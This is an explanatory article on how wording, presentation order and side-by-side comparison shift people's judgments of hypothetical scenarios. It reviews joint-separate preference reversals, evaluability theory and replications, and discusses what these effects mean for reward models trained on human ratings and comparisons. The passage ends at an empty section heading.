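# How wording, order and side-by-side comparison change judgments of hypothetical scenarios

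## When the presentation of a scenario changes its evaluation

People judge a hypothetical scenario by what happens in it, but their judgments also depend on how it is worded, what they saw before it, and whether an alternative appears beside it. Psychologists and economists have documented these effects since the late 1960s in judgments of things such as gambles, consumer goods and medical treatments. The effects now have practical importance for AI developers, who train systems on large collections of human judgments and need to know what those judgments measure.

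A dispute between two neighbours gives a clear case. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, asked people to take the part of a homeowner who is settling with a neighbour over a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800. Another gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two settlements side by side and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the $600/$800 settlement. When they saw one settlement at a time and rated how acceptable it was, 71% rated the equal split higher. (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the percentages.)

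The sums were the same throughout. Judging by the separate ratings, most participants would give up $100 to avoid ending up $200 behind the neighbour, but when they saw both settlements together, most would take the extra $100. Psychologists call rating options side by side joint evaluation and rating them one at a time separate evaluation. A change of ranking between the two is called a joint-separate reversal. The leading explanation is that people can easily tell whether a split is equal but need a comparison to tell whether $600 is a lot.

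### Two requirements of invariance

Theories of rational choice rule out such reversals, usually implicitly. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes the two parts of the principle behind these theories. Description invariance requires equivalent descriptions of an option to get the same evaluation, and procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of asking to produce the same ranking. Slovic notes that if either fails, a person's preferences cannot be represented as the maximisation of a utility, a single number for how much the person values each option.

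Whether a change in preference violates invariance then depends on what counts as equivalent. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker, on reflection, would regard them as the same problem. Few people would deny that "90 of 100 patients live through the operation" and "10 of 100 patients die" meet this standard. Someone who prefers surgery to radiation under one description but radiation under the other violates description invariance. The neighbour study shows a violation of procedure invariance, because both conditions described the settlements identically and each was a way of finding out which one the participant preferred.

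A defender of the participants could reply that the procedures are not equivalent. Taking $500 after turning down $600 may feel different from just getting $500, and a person who cares about that difference is not confused. Tversky and Kahneman allow for such cases. They mention regret, which makes an option's consequences depend on the alternative the person compares it to, and point out that options can then no longer be given a value "that does not depend on the other available options". The reply may well show that the participants are rational, but it gives up the single number per option, so anyone who wants to train a model to produce that number has the same problem whether or not the reply succeeds.

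### Wording, order and company

A scenario's wording, what comes before it and what appears beside it can all change while the scenario itself stays fixed. An experimenter could reword the earlier $600/$800 settlement as "$1,400 in total, of which you get $200 less than your neighbour", which is logically the same. If the rewording changes people's judgments, that is a framing effect. The experimenter could instead keep the words and first ask about another settlement, such as one where the neighbour gets everything. A change in judgment caused by what people saw or answered earlier is an order effect. Position bias is a related tendency to favour whatever comes first (or last) in a pair or list. The experimenter could also show the equal split next to the settlement or leave it out, which is the joint-separate distinction.

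Order effects are hard to separate from the effects of comparing scenarios. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum. In their example, a house hunter who sees several houses on the market at once compares them directly. If she rejects them all and then considers new houses one by one as they come up, she is formally in separate evaluation, but she still compares each new house with the ones she remembers. Evaluation is purely separate only when different people judge the different options. In the neighbour study, the ranking flipped even though each person rated both settlements, which the experimenters needed in order to know that 71% rated one above the other. When a remembered scenario shifts the rating of the next one, the shift can be both an order effect and a result of partly joint evaluation.

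The response scale is the kind of answer requested, such as a choice, a price or a rating of acceptability. Drawing on Goldstein and Einhorn (1987), Hsee and colleagues point out that the scale and the mode of evaluation can vary independently, and that most of the classic preference reversals came from changing the scale. The neighbour study changed both at once, since participants chose in the joint condition and rated in the separate one. On its own, it therefore cannot show how much of the reversal came from seeing the two settlements together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, removed this ambiguity by asking for a price in every condition, and rankings still reversed.

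Outside the laboratory, the type of response people give usually goes with whether they evaluate options jointly or separately. A person choosing between two options has to consider both, while a person setting a selling price typically thinks about one item alone. The same is true of judgments used in AI training. A developer who collects choices gets joint evaluations, intentionally or not, while one who collects ratings often gets evaluations that are close to separate.

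### How a value model learns from judgments

A value model is a learned function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. The closest widely used equivalent is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for shaping the behaviour of language models. People judge a language model's answers, the reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually build a reward model by adding a small component to an existing language model so that it outputs a single score instead of text. The mathematics is the same when the scored text describes a possible future instead of a chatbot's answer.

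Ratings and comparisons call for different training objectives. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used both. For ratings, they rescaled scores from a 1–7 scale to lie between 0 and 1 and trained a function f to minimise the average of

(σ(f(x)) − a)²

where a is the rescaled rating of item x and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction that minimises squared error is the mean. If half the raters give a scenario 0.3 and the other half 0.7, a well-fitted model predicts 0.5, a score that nobody gave.

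For comparisons the usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into probabilities of winning:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. Suppose A is the $600/$800 settlement with a score of 2.1 and B is the equal split with a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.33, or 75%, which matches the result in the joint condition of the neighbour study. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same 75%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether an outcome is good or bad in absolute terms.

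Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In practice, the developer minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each observed choice. In the example, each person who picks A adds a penalty of 0.29, and each person who picks B adds 1.39. The scores stop changing when the adjustments from all the choices cancel out. For a single pair, this happens when the predicted probability of A equals the share of people who picked A.

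*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares reward models trained on two versions of one dataset, with the same samples annotated by ratings in one version and by comparisons in the other. Models trained on ratings outperformed those trained on comparisons by a large margin. Part of that gap may arise because the comparison version left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, and the simple Bradley-Terry objective does not account for ties.

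In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to descriptions of the world, though with AI judges. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed pairs of them to 23 language models with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They then fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each outcome a bell curve of values instead of a single value, and used the centre of the curve as the outcome's utility. To deal with order effects, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. After pooling, a judge that always answers "A" has a 50–50 split between the two outcomes, so it can't be distinguished from a judge that is indifferent.

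### One stable value behind every answer

Both objectives rest on an assumption that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field: each response to a prompt has an unobserved reward, and human feedback gives partial and noisy observations of it. A rating is then a reading of one reward, and a comparison is a reading of the difference between two. Neither objective includes a term for the wording, what came earlier, or the option shown alongside.

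This does no harm as long as the errors are independent. Mistakes from carelessness, fatigue and misreading cancel out over enough answers, but a shift that most people share does not. In the neighbour study, the joint condition implies a score difference of 1.10 in favour of the $600/$800 settlement. If we turn the separate ratings into rankings, and count the remaining 29% as favouring that settlement, the difference is 0.90 in the other direction. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of answers from each condition would give a difference of 0.08, which is close to indifference and matches neither set of answers. With ten times as many participants, the estimate would be more precise but still about 0.08.

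In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break the assumption that feedback reflects genuine preferences into three parts: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining people's answers recovers the signal when they disagree. They think the assumption is a fair approximation when people share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold a stable view, and answer through a procedure that does not distort it. Much routine feedback, where one answer is clearly better than another, plausibly meets these conditions. The assumption is weakest for novel scenarios, and a description of civilisation in a thousand years seems about as novel as a scenario can be. People tend to form judgments of novel scenarios on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.

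Slovic reaches a similar view from the older experiments and illustrates it with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. A value model fits the first umpire, because it assumes that the value already exists, as a body temperature does, and that people report it with some error. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire, and that asking people for a preference helps to create it.

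One can reasonably defend training on such answers by treating a person's choice of A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the answers vary because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently on different occasions, but not when the answers follow surface wording or the order of presentation, or when the person had no preference to begin with. The formulas above cannot distinguish these cases. The problem also occurs outside dollar splits, since Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers frequently disagreed.

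### Study designs and effect sizes

Experiments on presentation come in two designs. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version of the material, and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions, and the experimenter compares that person's responses. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, explains that within-subjects studies are statistically more efficient because stable differences between people cancel out, but that practice and carry-over from earlier versions can contaminate responses to later ones. Counterbalancing, which means showing the versions in every order equally often, helps with carry-over. Greenwald adds that between-subjects designs also have a context, which the single version provides.

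In a study by Birnbaum (1999), people who judged the size of the number 9 rated it larger than other people rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced this result to the 1–10 response scale and the task instructions, although it had seemed to prove that people compare each number with a different set of numbers. A gap between two groups' ratings can therefore come from the scale rather than from a difference in how people value what they rate.

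Experiments on joint and separate evaluation often combine within-subject and between-subject designs. In Hsee's studies, one group priced both options and two other groups priced one each, so the joint gap is the difference between prices from the same people, and the separate gap is the difference between prices from different people. Hsee tested for a reversal by subtracting one gap from the other and dividing by a standard error that includes the variance of all three groups. He also distinguished a reversal, in which the preference switches to the other option, from the more familiar case in which an effect appears within subjects but weakens between them.

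Researchers often compare results across different scales using the effect size d, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. If one wording of a scenario gets an average rating of 6, another gets 5, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings are bell-shaped, a d of 0.5 means that a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time.

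In within-subjects studies, some researchers calculate d by dividing the average difference by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of the ratings. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.8, this raises d for the same one-point difference from 0.5 to about 0.8.

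## Theory: why some qualities count only in comparison

According to the evaluability hypothesis, joint-separate reversals happen because people can judge some of an option's qualities, or attributes, alone and others only by comparison. Hsee proposed the hypothesis in 1996 and developed it more fully with colleagues in 1999.

A person can understand an attribute's value without knowing whether it is good or bad. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, a traveller learns that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50 a night. The traveller understands the price but can't tell whether it is good without knowing what other rooms there cost. Hsee and colleagues call this missing knowledge evaluability information. It includes the average value, the best and worst possible values, and anything else that helps a person judge whether a value is good or bad. An attribute can therefore be hard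 for one person to judge but easy for another, such as a local hotel manager who sees the $50 price.

### Three evaluation functions

An evaluation function gives the rating that people would assign to each possible value of an attribute in separate evaluation. Its shape depends on what they know. Hsee and colleagues illustrate this with two business school applicants who are identical except that one scored 610 on the admission test and the other 590. They assume that the judges care about the score and know that higher is better. Anyone who sees both applicants will then favour the one with 610. The result is less obvious when two groups of judges each see only one applicant.

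If the judges know nothing else about the test, the function is a flat line. A score of 610 might be excellent or very poor, so individual guesses may vary widely, but their average is near neutral. The same is true of 590, so the two applicants get about the same rating.

If judges know only a neutral point, such as the average score, the function is close to a step: everything above that point looks good and everything below it looks bad. If the average is 500, the applicants with scores of 590 and 610 both look good, and their ratings barely differ. If the average is 600, the 610 looks good and the 590 looks bad.

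If the judges know the worst and best possible scores, the function slopes upward across the whole range, and it is steeper when the range is narrow. On a test that runs from 550 to 650, a score of 590 is 40% of the way up and 610 is 60%. On a test that runs from 400 to 800, the same scores are 47.5% and 52.5% of the way up. The 20-point difference should therefore affect ratings more on the first test. Hsee and colleagues cite an experiment by Beattie and Baron (1991) in which changing the range affected ratings only when people were judging something unfamiliar.

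Real functions are less simple because people guess what they don't know. Someone who knows only that the average is 600 will probably assume that 601 is nothing special and 700 is very good, which turns the step into an S-shaped curve. People who know only the range may treat its midpoint as neutral, which makes the curve steepest there.

### The score study

Hsee and colleagues tested these shapes on 294 students at a large Midwestern university. Each student played an admissions officer and rated a foreign applicant named Jane on her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The only evidence was Jane's score on an invented exam, which the instructions described as a good measure of that potential. Her score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Some students read that they had no idea how scores were distributed. Others learned that the average was 1,250,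 and the rest learned that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. Each student saw one of the 12 resulting versions. The average ratings were:

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the distribution | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

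The average rating rose by 0.71 points from the lowest score to the highest among students who knew neither the average score nor the range, by 2.28 among those who knew the average, and by 5.26 among those who knew the range. The middle row shows a clear step at the average score, since 1.69 of the 2.28 points come between 1,200 and 1,300, the scores on either side of it. In the bottom row, the ratings for all the scores differed significantly from one another.

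The flat line is the least secure of the three results. Each version had only about 25 students, and although the 0.71-point rise in ratings was not statistically significant, ratings went up with every increase in the score. Hsee and colleagues think the students drew on what they knew about other tests. Telling students they had "no idea" of the distribution may also have pushed their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The flat line probably describes a limiting case, because people are rarely so completely ignorant outside an invented exam.

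### From one attribute to a reversal

A reversal requires two attributes that favour different options. In the neighbour study, these were the participant's own payoff, which is hard to judge alone, and equality, which is easy to judge alone. Seeing both settlements makes the extra $100 obvious, while the inequality was already obvious. The comparison therefore adds weight mainly to the attribute that is hard to judge alone.

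This makes the direction of any reversal predictable. The option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute can win in joint evaluation and lose in separate evaluation, but not the other way round. Whether the ranking flips depends on how much people care about each attribute and how far apart the options are. *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication that included one of Hsee's experiments, found a clear difference between two job candidates in separate evaluation. The difference almost vanished in joint evaluation, but the ranking did not reverse. This still fits the hypothesis, which is about a change in the weight people give each attribute.

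The hypothesis would be circular if researchers decided which attribute was hard to judge only after seeing the results. Hsee avoided this by asking participants, on a four-point scale, whether they had any idea how good a given value was. He also made one attribute easier to judge by telling participants the range of sound-distortion ratings among CD players, and a reversal that had appeared without this information went away.

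### A model of what comparison adds

Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, derive the same pattern from Bayesian statistics, the rules for combining prior beliefs with new evidence. In their model, people are unsure how much an option is worth to them. A judge begins with a prior expectation m for the value of an attribute, with variance σp², and by thinking about the option gets an estimate s, whose errors have variance σε². The judge's best guess is then

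λs + (1 − λ)m, where λ = σp² / (σp² + σε²)

If an attribute is hard to judge, the error variance is large, so λ is close to zero and the guess stays near m whatever the option is like, which produces the flat function.

Suppose option J is worth 1 on a hard attribute and −1 on an easy one, and option S is worth −1 on the hard attribute and 1 on the easy one, so the two are equally good overall. Let the prior mean m be 0 and the prior variance 4, with an error variance of 36 for the hard attribute and 0.25 for the easy one. Then λ is 0.1 for the hard attribute and 0.94 for the easy one. If the judges' estimates happen to equal the true values, then in separate evaluation J is rated 0.2 higher than S on the hard attribute and 1.9 lower on the easy one, which puts S ahead by 1.7 overall.

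In joint evaluation, the judge can also see which option is better on each attribute. Once the judge learns that J is better than S on the hard attribute, they can rule out every case in which J is worse, so they raise their guess for J and lower their guess for S. These shifts are larger when the judge is more uncertain. With the numbers above, and assuming that the judge never mistakes which option is better, J's lead on the hard attribute grows from 0.2 to 2.2. S's lead on the easy attribute stays at 1.9 because the judge was already nearly certain that S was better. J is now ahead by 0.3 overall, so the ranking has reversed even though the judge used all the information correctly.

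The comparison in this example shows which option is better but not by how much. If J and S differed by only a tenth as much on the hard attribute, the gap in joint evaluation would still be 2.1. So joint evaluation can make people overreact to a small difference they would hardly notice in separate evaluation. Dean and colleagues soften this result by allowing for mistakes about which option is better, which are more likely when the difference is small. They also show how to add direct information about the size of the difference.

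### General evaluability theory

Lu and Hsee (2018), in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*, review a broader 2010 version of the hypothesis, called general evaluability theory. It concerns how strongly people react to different values of something they care about, whether or not any ranking reverses. Evaluability depends jointly on the mode of evaluation, the judge's knowledge of the attribute, and whether sensitivity to the attribute is inborn or learned. People can feel that a room at 5°C is too cold without being taught, but they have to learn what counts as a large diamond. Comparison should therefore matter most for learned attributes that the judge knows little about.

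The theory offers an explanation of duration neglect, the finding that people's ratings of an experience depend surprisingly little on how long it lasted. A patient who rates a single medical procedure knows how much it hurt, but may not know whether 20 minutes is long for such a procedure. The theory predicts that duration will affect the rating more if the patient compares the procedure with one that took 40 minutes, or knows how long such procedures usually take.

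It gives a similar explanation of scope neglect, the frequent survey finding that support for a cause barely rises with the number of people or animals it would help. Such numbers have no obvious best value, but percentages do. In an example from Hsee and colleagues, one programme saves 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second only 4,000, but they expect the second to get more support in separate evaluation, because anyone can tell that 80% is a lot.

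Knowing the scale may not make people sensitive to magnitude. *When Is More Better?* lists reliance on feeling as a cause of insensitivity, alongside low evaluability and separate evaluation. Someone who goes by how upsetting a scenario feels might rate a thousand deaths and a million deaths about the same. In the two experiments of *The Intricate Nature of Evaluability* (2026), giving participants a base rate for comparison made their ratings more sensitive to magnitude, but positive or negative wording biased the ratings with or without the base rate.

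### Rival explanations

The CD player result is the main evidence against accounts that leave out evaluability. The prominence principle holds that the most important attribute gets extra weight in choice, and one such account extends this principle to joint evaluation in general. Hsee points out that telling people the range of distortion ratings shouldn't change which attribute they consider most important, yet it removed the reversal.

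Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) proposed that reversals come from a conflict between what people want and what they think they should do. In the neighbour study, equality would be what people want and the larger payoff what they think they should take. On this account, people are freer to follow what they want when they evaluate options separately. Hsee and colleagues object that it is often hard to say beforehand which attribute people think they should favour. In a choice between two programmers, it could be either grades or experience. The account also doesn't explain why information about a range would eliminate a reversal. Hsee and colleagues accept it as a possible explanation when money conflicts with fairness, and say further research would have to settle how much each mechanism contributes.

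Another explanation of the neighbour study works even if everyone knows exactly what $600 is worth to them. Hsee notes that people in separate evaluation may value each amount and then add up the results, while people in joint evaluation may first subtract one option from the other and then value the differences. Suppose the value of an amount is its square root. The values of $600 and $500 then differ by only about 2, but the value of a $100 difference is 10. Being $200 behind the neighbour counts for about 14 in both kinds of evaluation. If participants give their own payoff twice as much weight as their standing relative to the neighbour, the difference in payoff counts for about 4 in separate evaluation, which is less than 14, and 20 in joint evaluation, which is more, so their preference reverses. This account can't explain the CD player result, since learning the range of distortion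 ratings has no obvious effect on how people do the arithmetic, but the neighbour study alone can't rule it out.

Some reversals occur between options of different kinds, such as a disease and a threat to coral reefs. The proposed explanation is that people who evaluate each problem separately compare it with others in its category. A fairly minor disease then looks unimportant for a disease, while serious reef damage looks important for an environmental problem. Lu and Hsee list this among the alternative explanations, but Hsee and colleagues treat it as a complement to their own, with the category supplying the evaluability information.

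The options-as-information account is harder to separate from evaluability. It holds that people shown two options learn about the market from them. If one programmer has written 10 programs in an unfamiliar language and another has written 70, an employer who sees both can infer that 10 is probably low. Sher and McKenzie (2014) tested this in two stages. In the first, participants saw one or both candidates and estimated how much experience programmers typically have. In the second, each new participant received one of these estimates as background information and set a salary for a single candidate. These salaries showed the same reversal even though nobody in the second stage had seen two candidates, so the inferences alone were enough to produce the effect.

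That result gives evaluability a mechanism more than it refutes it, but it also means that people were reasoning sensibly from the sample they saw. Their reasoning depends on the sample being informative, and in an experiment the researcher picks the pair. Raters shown one future with 10 billion people and another with 12 billion may conclude that 10 billion is low for a future, when they have learned only which two numbers the researcher chose.

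Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, argue that when an experiment uses two attributes, it can't show whether joint evaluation gave more weight to the hard-to-judge one, less weight to the easy one, or both. They therefore varied one attribute at a time and distinguished its evaluability from its justifiability, meaning whether people believe they should base a decision on it. The number of programs a programmer has written, such as 100 or 200, is justifiable but hard to judge alone, so it should matter more in joint evaluation. Whether the programmer belongs to a minority that faces discrimination is easy to judge but hard to justify using, so it should matter more in separate evaluation. Four experiments supported both predictions, including one in a natural setting and one that varied evaluability and justifiability independently. The second prediction goes beyond the original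 hypothesis, which held that comparison mainly adds weight to hard-to-judge attributes and does little to reduce the weight of easy ones.

Lu and Hsee also mention explanations based on two kinds of thinking, one quick and emotional and the other slow and deliberate. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites studies in which joint evaluation took longer and led to less emotional, more quantitative reasoning. It also notes that the attribute people can judge without a comparison is often qualitative, while the one that needs a comparison is almost always numerical. An experiment that compares a qualitative attribute with a numerical one therefore can't easily separate this account from evaluability. The CD player experiment can, because both attributes were numerical and only the information about one of them changed.

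### Hard-to-judge features of described futures

The experiments above concerned job applicants, household goods and the like, so applying the theory to possible futures is an inference. The theory suggests that raters who see one future at a time will give population size very little weight. Few people have any sense of a best or worst population for a civilisation. Many know that about 8 billion people are alive today, and if they use that as the neutral point, the function is a step at 8 billion. They would see futures with 20 billion and 20 trillion people as "more than now" and rate them similarly, though the second has a thousand times as many people.

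Much the same should be true of duration. A million years and a billion years are both far longer than recorded history, and raters have no experience that would help them tell the two apart.

Small probabilities need a different argument, because probability has a known worst and best value. Hsee and colleagues see no reason to think that the chance of winning an ordinary gamble is hard to judge alone. But in the theory, how sharply judgments change with a value depends on the range of possible values, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction differs from a 1 in 1,000,000 risk by less than 0.01% of the range from 0 to 1. People judging either risk alone would probably consider it "very unlikely", even though the first is a hundred times the second.

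Yes-or-no features should dominate instead. Hsee and colleagues note that these are often easy to judge because people know the alternative, as with whether an accountant is licensed. Whether people in a future are free and whether humanity survives are both yes-or-no features. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines this bias as weighting attributes by how easy they are to evaluate instead of by what people would consider relevant on reflection. A value model trained on separate ratings would learn those weights. If Li and Hsee are right, it would also pick up more of the influences that raters would be reluctant to defend, such as whether the inhabitants resemble the raters, than a model trained on side-by-side comparisons.

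Joint evaluation may not always be the better guide. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either mode is reliable, and Hsee and colleagues think the answer depends on the goal. They give the example of a shopper who compares two loudspeakers and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home, with nothing to compare it to, the shopper can't hear the difference but sees the ugliness every day. People living in a hypothetical future would likewise have no alternative to compare it with, which is a reason to trust separate evaluation of what their daily lives would be like. This reason doesn't apply to judgments about the size of the population, because no inhabitant experiences the total.

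The theory suggests that telling raters the worst and best values would improve separate ratings, but someone has to choose those values. A rise from 8 to 9 billion people covers a tenth of a scale from zero to 10 billion, but a thousandth of a scale from zero to a trillion. Beattie and Baron found that the range affects ratings of unfamiliar quantities, such as future populations, so the choice of scale would probably affect the value model's estimate of how much a billion extra people are worth.

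## Experiments on judging options together and one at a time

One joint-separate reversal involves how much people would pay for used music dictionaries. Hsee asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine that they were music majors in a used bookshop, planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both and said how much they would pay for each. The others read that the shop had only one music dictionary and said how much they would pay for it. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller, like-new one.

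The programmer study used the same design with 112 students, who played the owner of a consulting firm hiring someone to program in a language called KY. Both candidates had computer science degrees from the students' own university. One had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. According to Hsee and colleagues, students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with high grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with high grades. Seeing both candidates moved the experienced programmer from $5,900 behind to $2,000 ahead, mostly because offers to that candidate rose by $6,400 once students could see that 70 programs was a lot compared with 10. Everyone answered with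 a salary, so this reversal can't come from a change of response scale, as reversals between choices and prices can.

The CD player experiment shows that raters can miss a flaw when they don't know how to judge the number describing it. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. In separate evaluation, participants priced them at $212 and $256 on average. Hsee then told other participants that distortion on most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, which put the 20-disc player near the bottom of the market. In separate evaluation, this group priced the 20-disc player at only $177, while the price of the 5-disc player barely changed, at $222. People who didn't know the range had assumed the 20-disc player's distortion was acceptable. A rater could overlook a serious flaw in a described future in the same way, if the flaw appeared only as an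 unfamiliar number.

In both studies, the gap between the two options clearly changed with the mode of evaluation, which is what Hsee's test for a reversal measures. The evidence for a full reversal is weaker, because that also requires a reliable preference in each mode. When people judged the dictionaries separately, their preference for the intact one had a p-value of 0.1, which means that a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten by chance alone. The evidence that people preferred the experienced programmer in joint evaluation was no stronger. The experiments with CD players and television sets each had the same weakness in one mode. The change in the gap matters for a value model even without a reversal, because training uses the size of differences as well as their direction.

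Reversals have also appeared in judgments of politicians and jobs. In a study by Lowenthal (1993), people voted for a congressional candidate who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, they favoured the one with the clean record, though the study had also changed the response scale from votes to ratings. Bazerman and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 1994 when MBA students judged hypothetical job offers. Some offers paid well but paid comparable colleagues even more, and the students found these more acceptable in joint than in separate evaluation. That result is a slight problem for the evaluability hypothesis, since MBA students presumably know what a good salary is. Hsee and colleagues reply that seeing two offers made salaries even easier to judge. This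 may be true, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if its defenders can always give that reply.

### When less is worth more

In all the studies so far, each option was better in some respect, so neither answer was a mistake. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed this trade-off. In one version, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it partly empty. Another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, so the ice cream rose above the rim. The first serving was better because it contained more ice cream, and the empty space in the cup took nothing away from it. A second version, with 98 students, replaced the measurements with life-size drawings and filled the larger cup exactly to the top.

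For the dinnerware study, 104 students imagined a clearance sale at a shop where sets usually cost $30 to $60. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 31 intact pieces. The average prices in the three studies were:

| Option | Price when seen together | Price when seen alone |
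|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream, cup underfilled | $1.85 | $1.66 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, cup overfilled | $1.56 | $2.26 |
| Larger serving, drawings only | $2.02 | $1.80 |
| Smaller serving, drawings only | $1.81 | $2.23 |
| Dinnerware with 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | $32.03 | $23.25 |
| Dinnerware with 24 intact pieces, none broken | $29.70 | $32.69 |

When students judged each dinnerware set on its own, adding seven good pieces and nine broken ones lowered the price by 29%. Hsee's explanation is that students can't easily say what 31 intact pieces are worth, but they can tell that a set with broken pieces is worse than it should be. They use the total number of pieces as a reference point, much as they use the size of the cup when judging the ice cream.

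In a related study, 83 students rated the generosity of a friend who had given them a present. A $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50 made the friend look more generous than a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. The average ratings were 5.63 and 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6. The price ranges, which should make a price easier to judge, helped the students compare each present with others of its kind. This led them away from the question of generosity, since the friend who gave the coat had spent more.

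Hsee notes that nobody knowingly preferred less ice cream to more, because the people who priced the overfilled cup never saw the larger serving. He expects the effect to disappear among people in the ice cream business, who know what 7 or 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup.

Another way to describe the dinnerware result is that people judged the set by the average quality of its pieces when they should have added up the pieces' value. Raters could make a similar mistake when judging descriptions of futures. Suppose one future contains 10 billion people with excellent lives, and another contains the same 10 billion plus a billion more whose lives are good but not excellent. Raters who see the second future alone might mark it down for being mixed. A value model trained on their ratings would then seem to have learned the philosophical position that average welfare matters more than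 total welfare, when the raters had only reacted to the mixed quality of the lives described.

### The replication

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the gift study, the first ice cream study and the dinnerware study with 403 participants, after registering their plans in advance. The surprising half of Hsee's results held up in all three. The obvious half, that people who see both options value the larger one more, did much worse. The effect sizes were:

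| Preference | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Scarf over coat, separate evaluation | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Smaller ice cream, separate evaluation | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Smaller dinnerware set, separate evaluation | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Larger ice cream, joint evaluation | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Larger dinnerware set, joint evaluation | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The 95% interval for the last result runs from −0.05 to 0.23, so participants who saw both dinnerware sets may have had no preference for the larger one. The replication's joint figures also use the within-person version of d, which usually gives a larger effect when a person's two prices are closely related. The joint preferences may therefore be weaker than a direct comparison with the separate ones suggests.

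*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), concludes that the mechanism Hsee proposed may not be supported. On his account, people in joint evaluation see which option contains more and price it higher. If they still don't pay more for the larger set, something other than the lack of a comparison may have made it less appealing.

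The dinnerware result may have a more mundane explanation. The extra intact pieces were six cups and one saucer. A buyer could reasonably think that six cups with one saucer between them are worth nothing, especially if they come with nine broken pieces to throw away, and so pay the same for both sets without making a mistake. This explanation doesn't work for the ice cream, because the larger serving just has more of what the buyer wants. But the joint preference for the ice cream did replicate, at about a third of its original size, and the original study, with only 69 participants in three groups, was too small to measure it precisely.

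The difference between the two modes still holds. Participants who saw only one dinnerware set clearly favoured the smaller one, while those who saw both were close to indifferent. *Choice Bracketing revisited* found much the same with Hsee's job candidates. These results cast doubt on the claim that comparison reliably leads people to the better option. Side-by-side questions should remove a good part of the less-is-better error, but a developer can't count on them to produce the right ranking.

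### Traders, surveys and hiring

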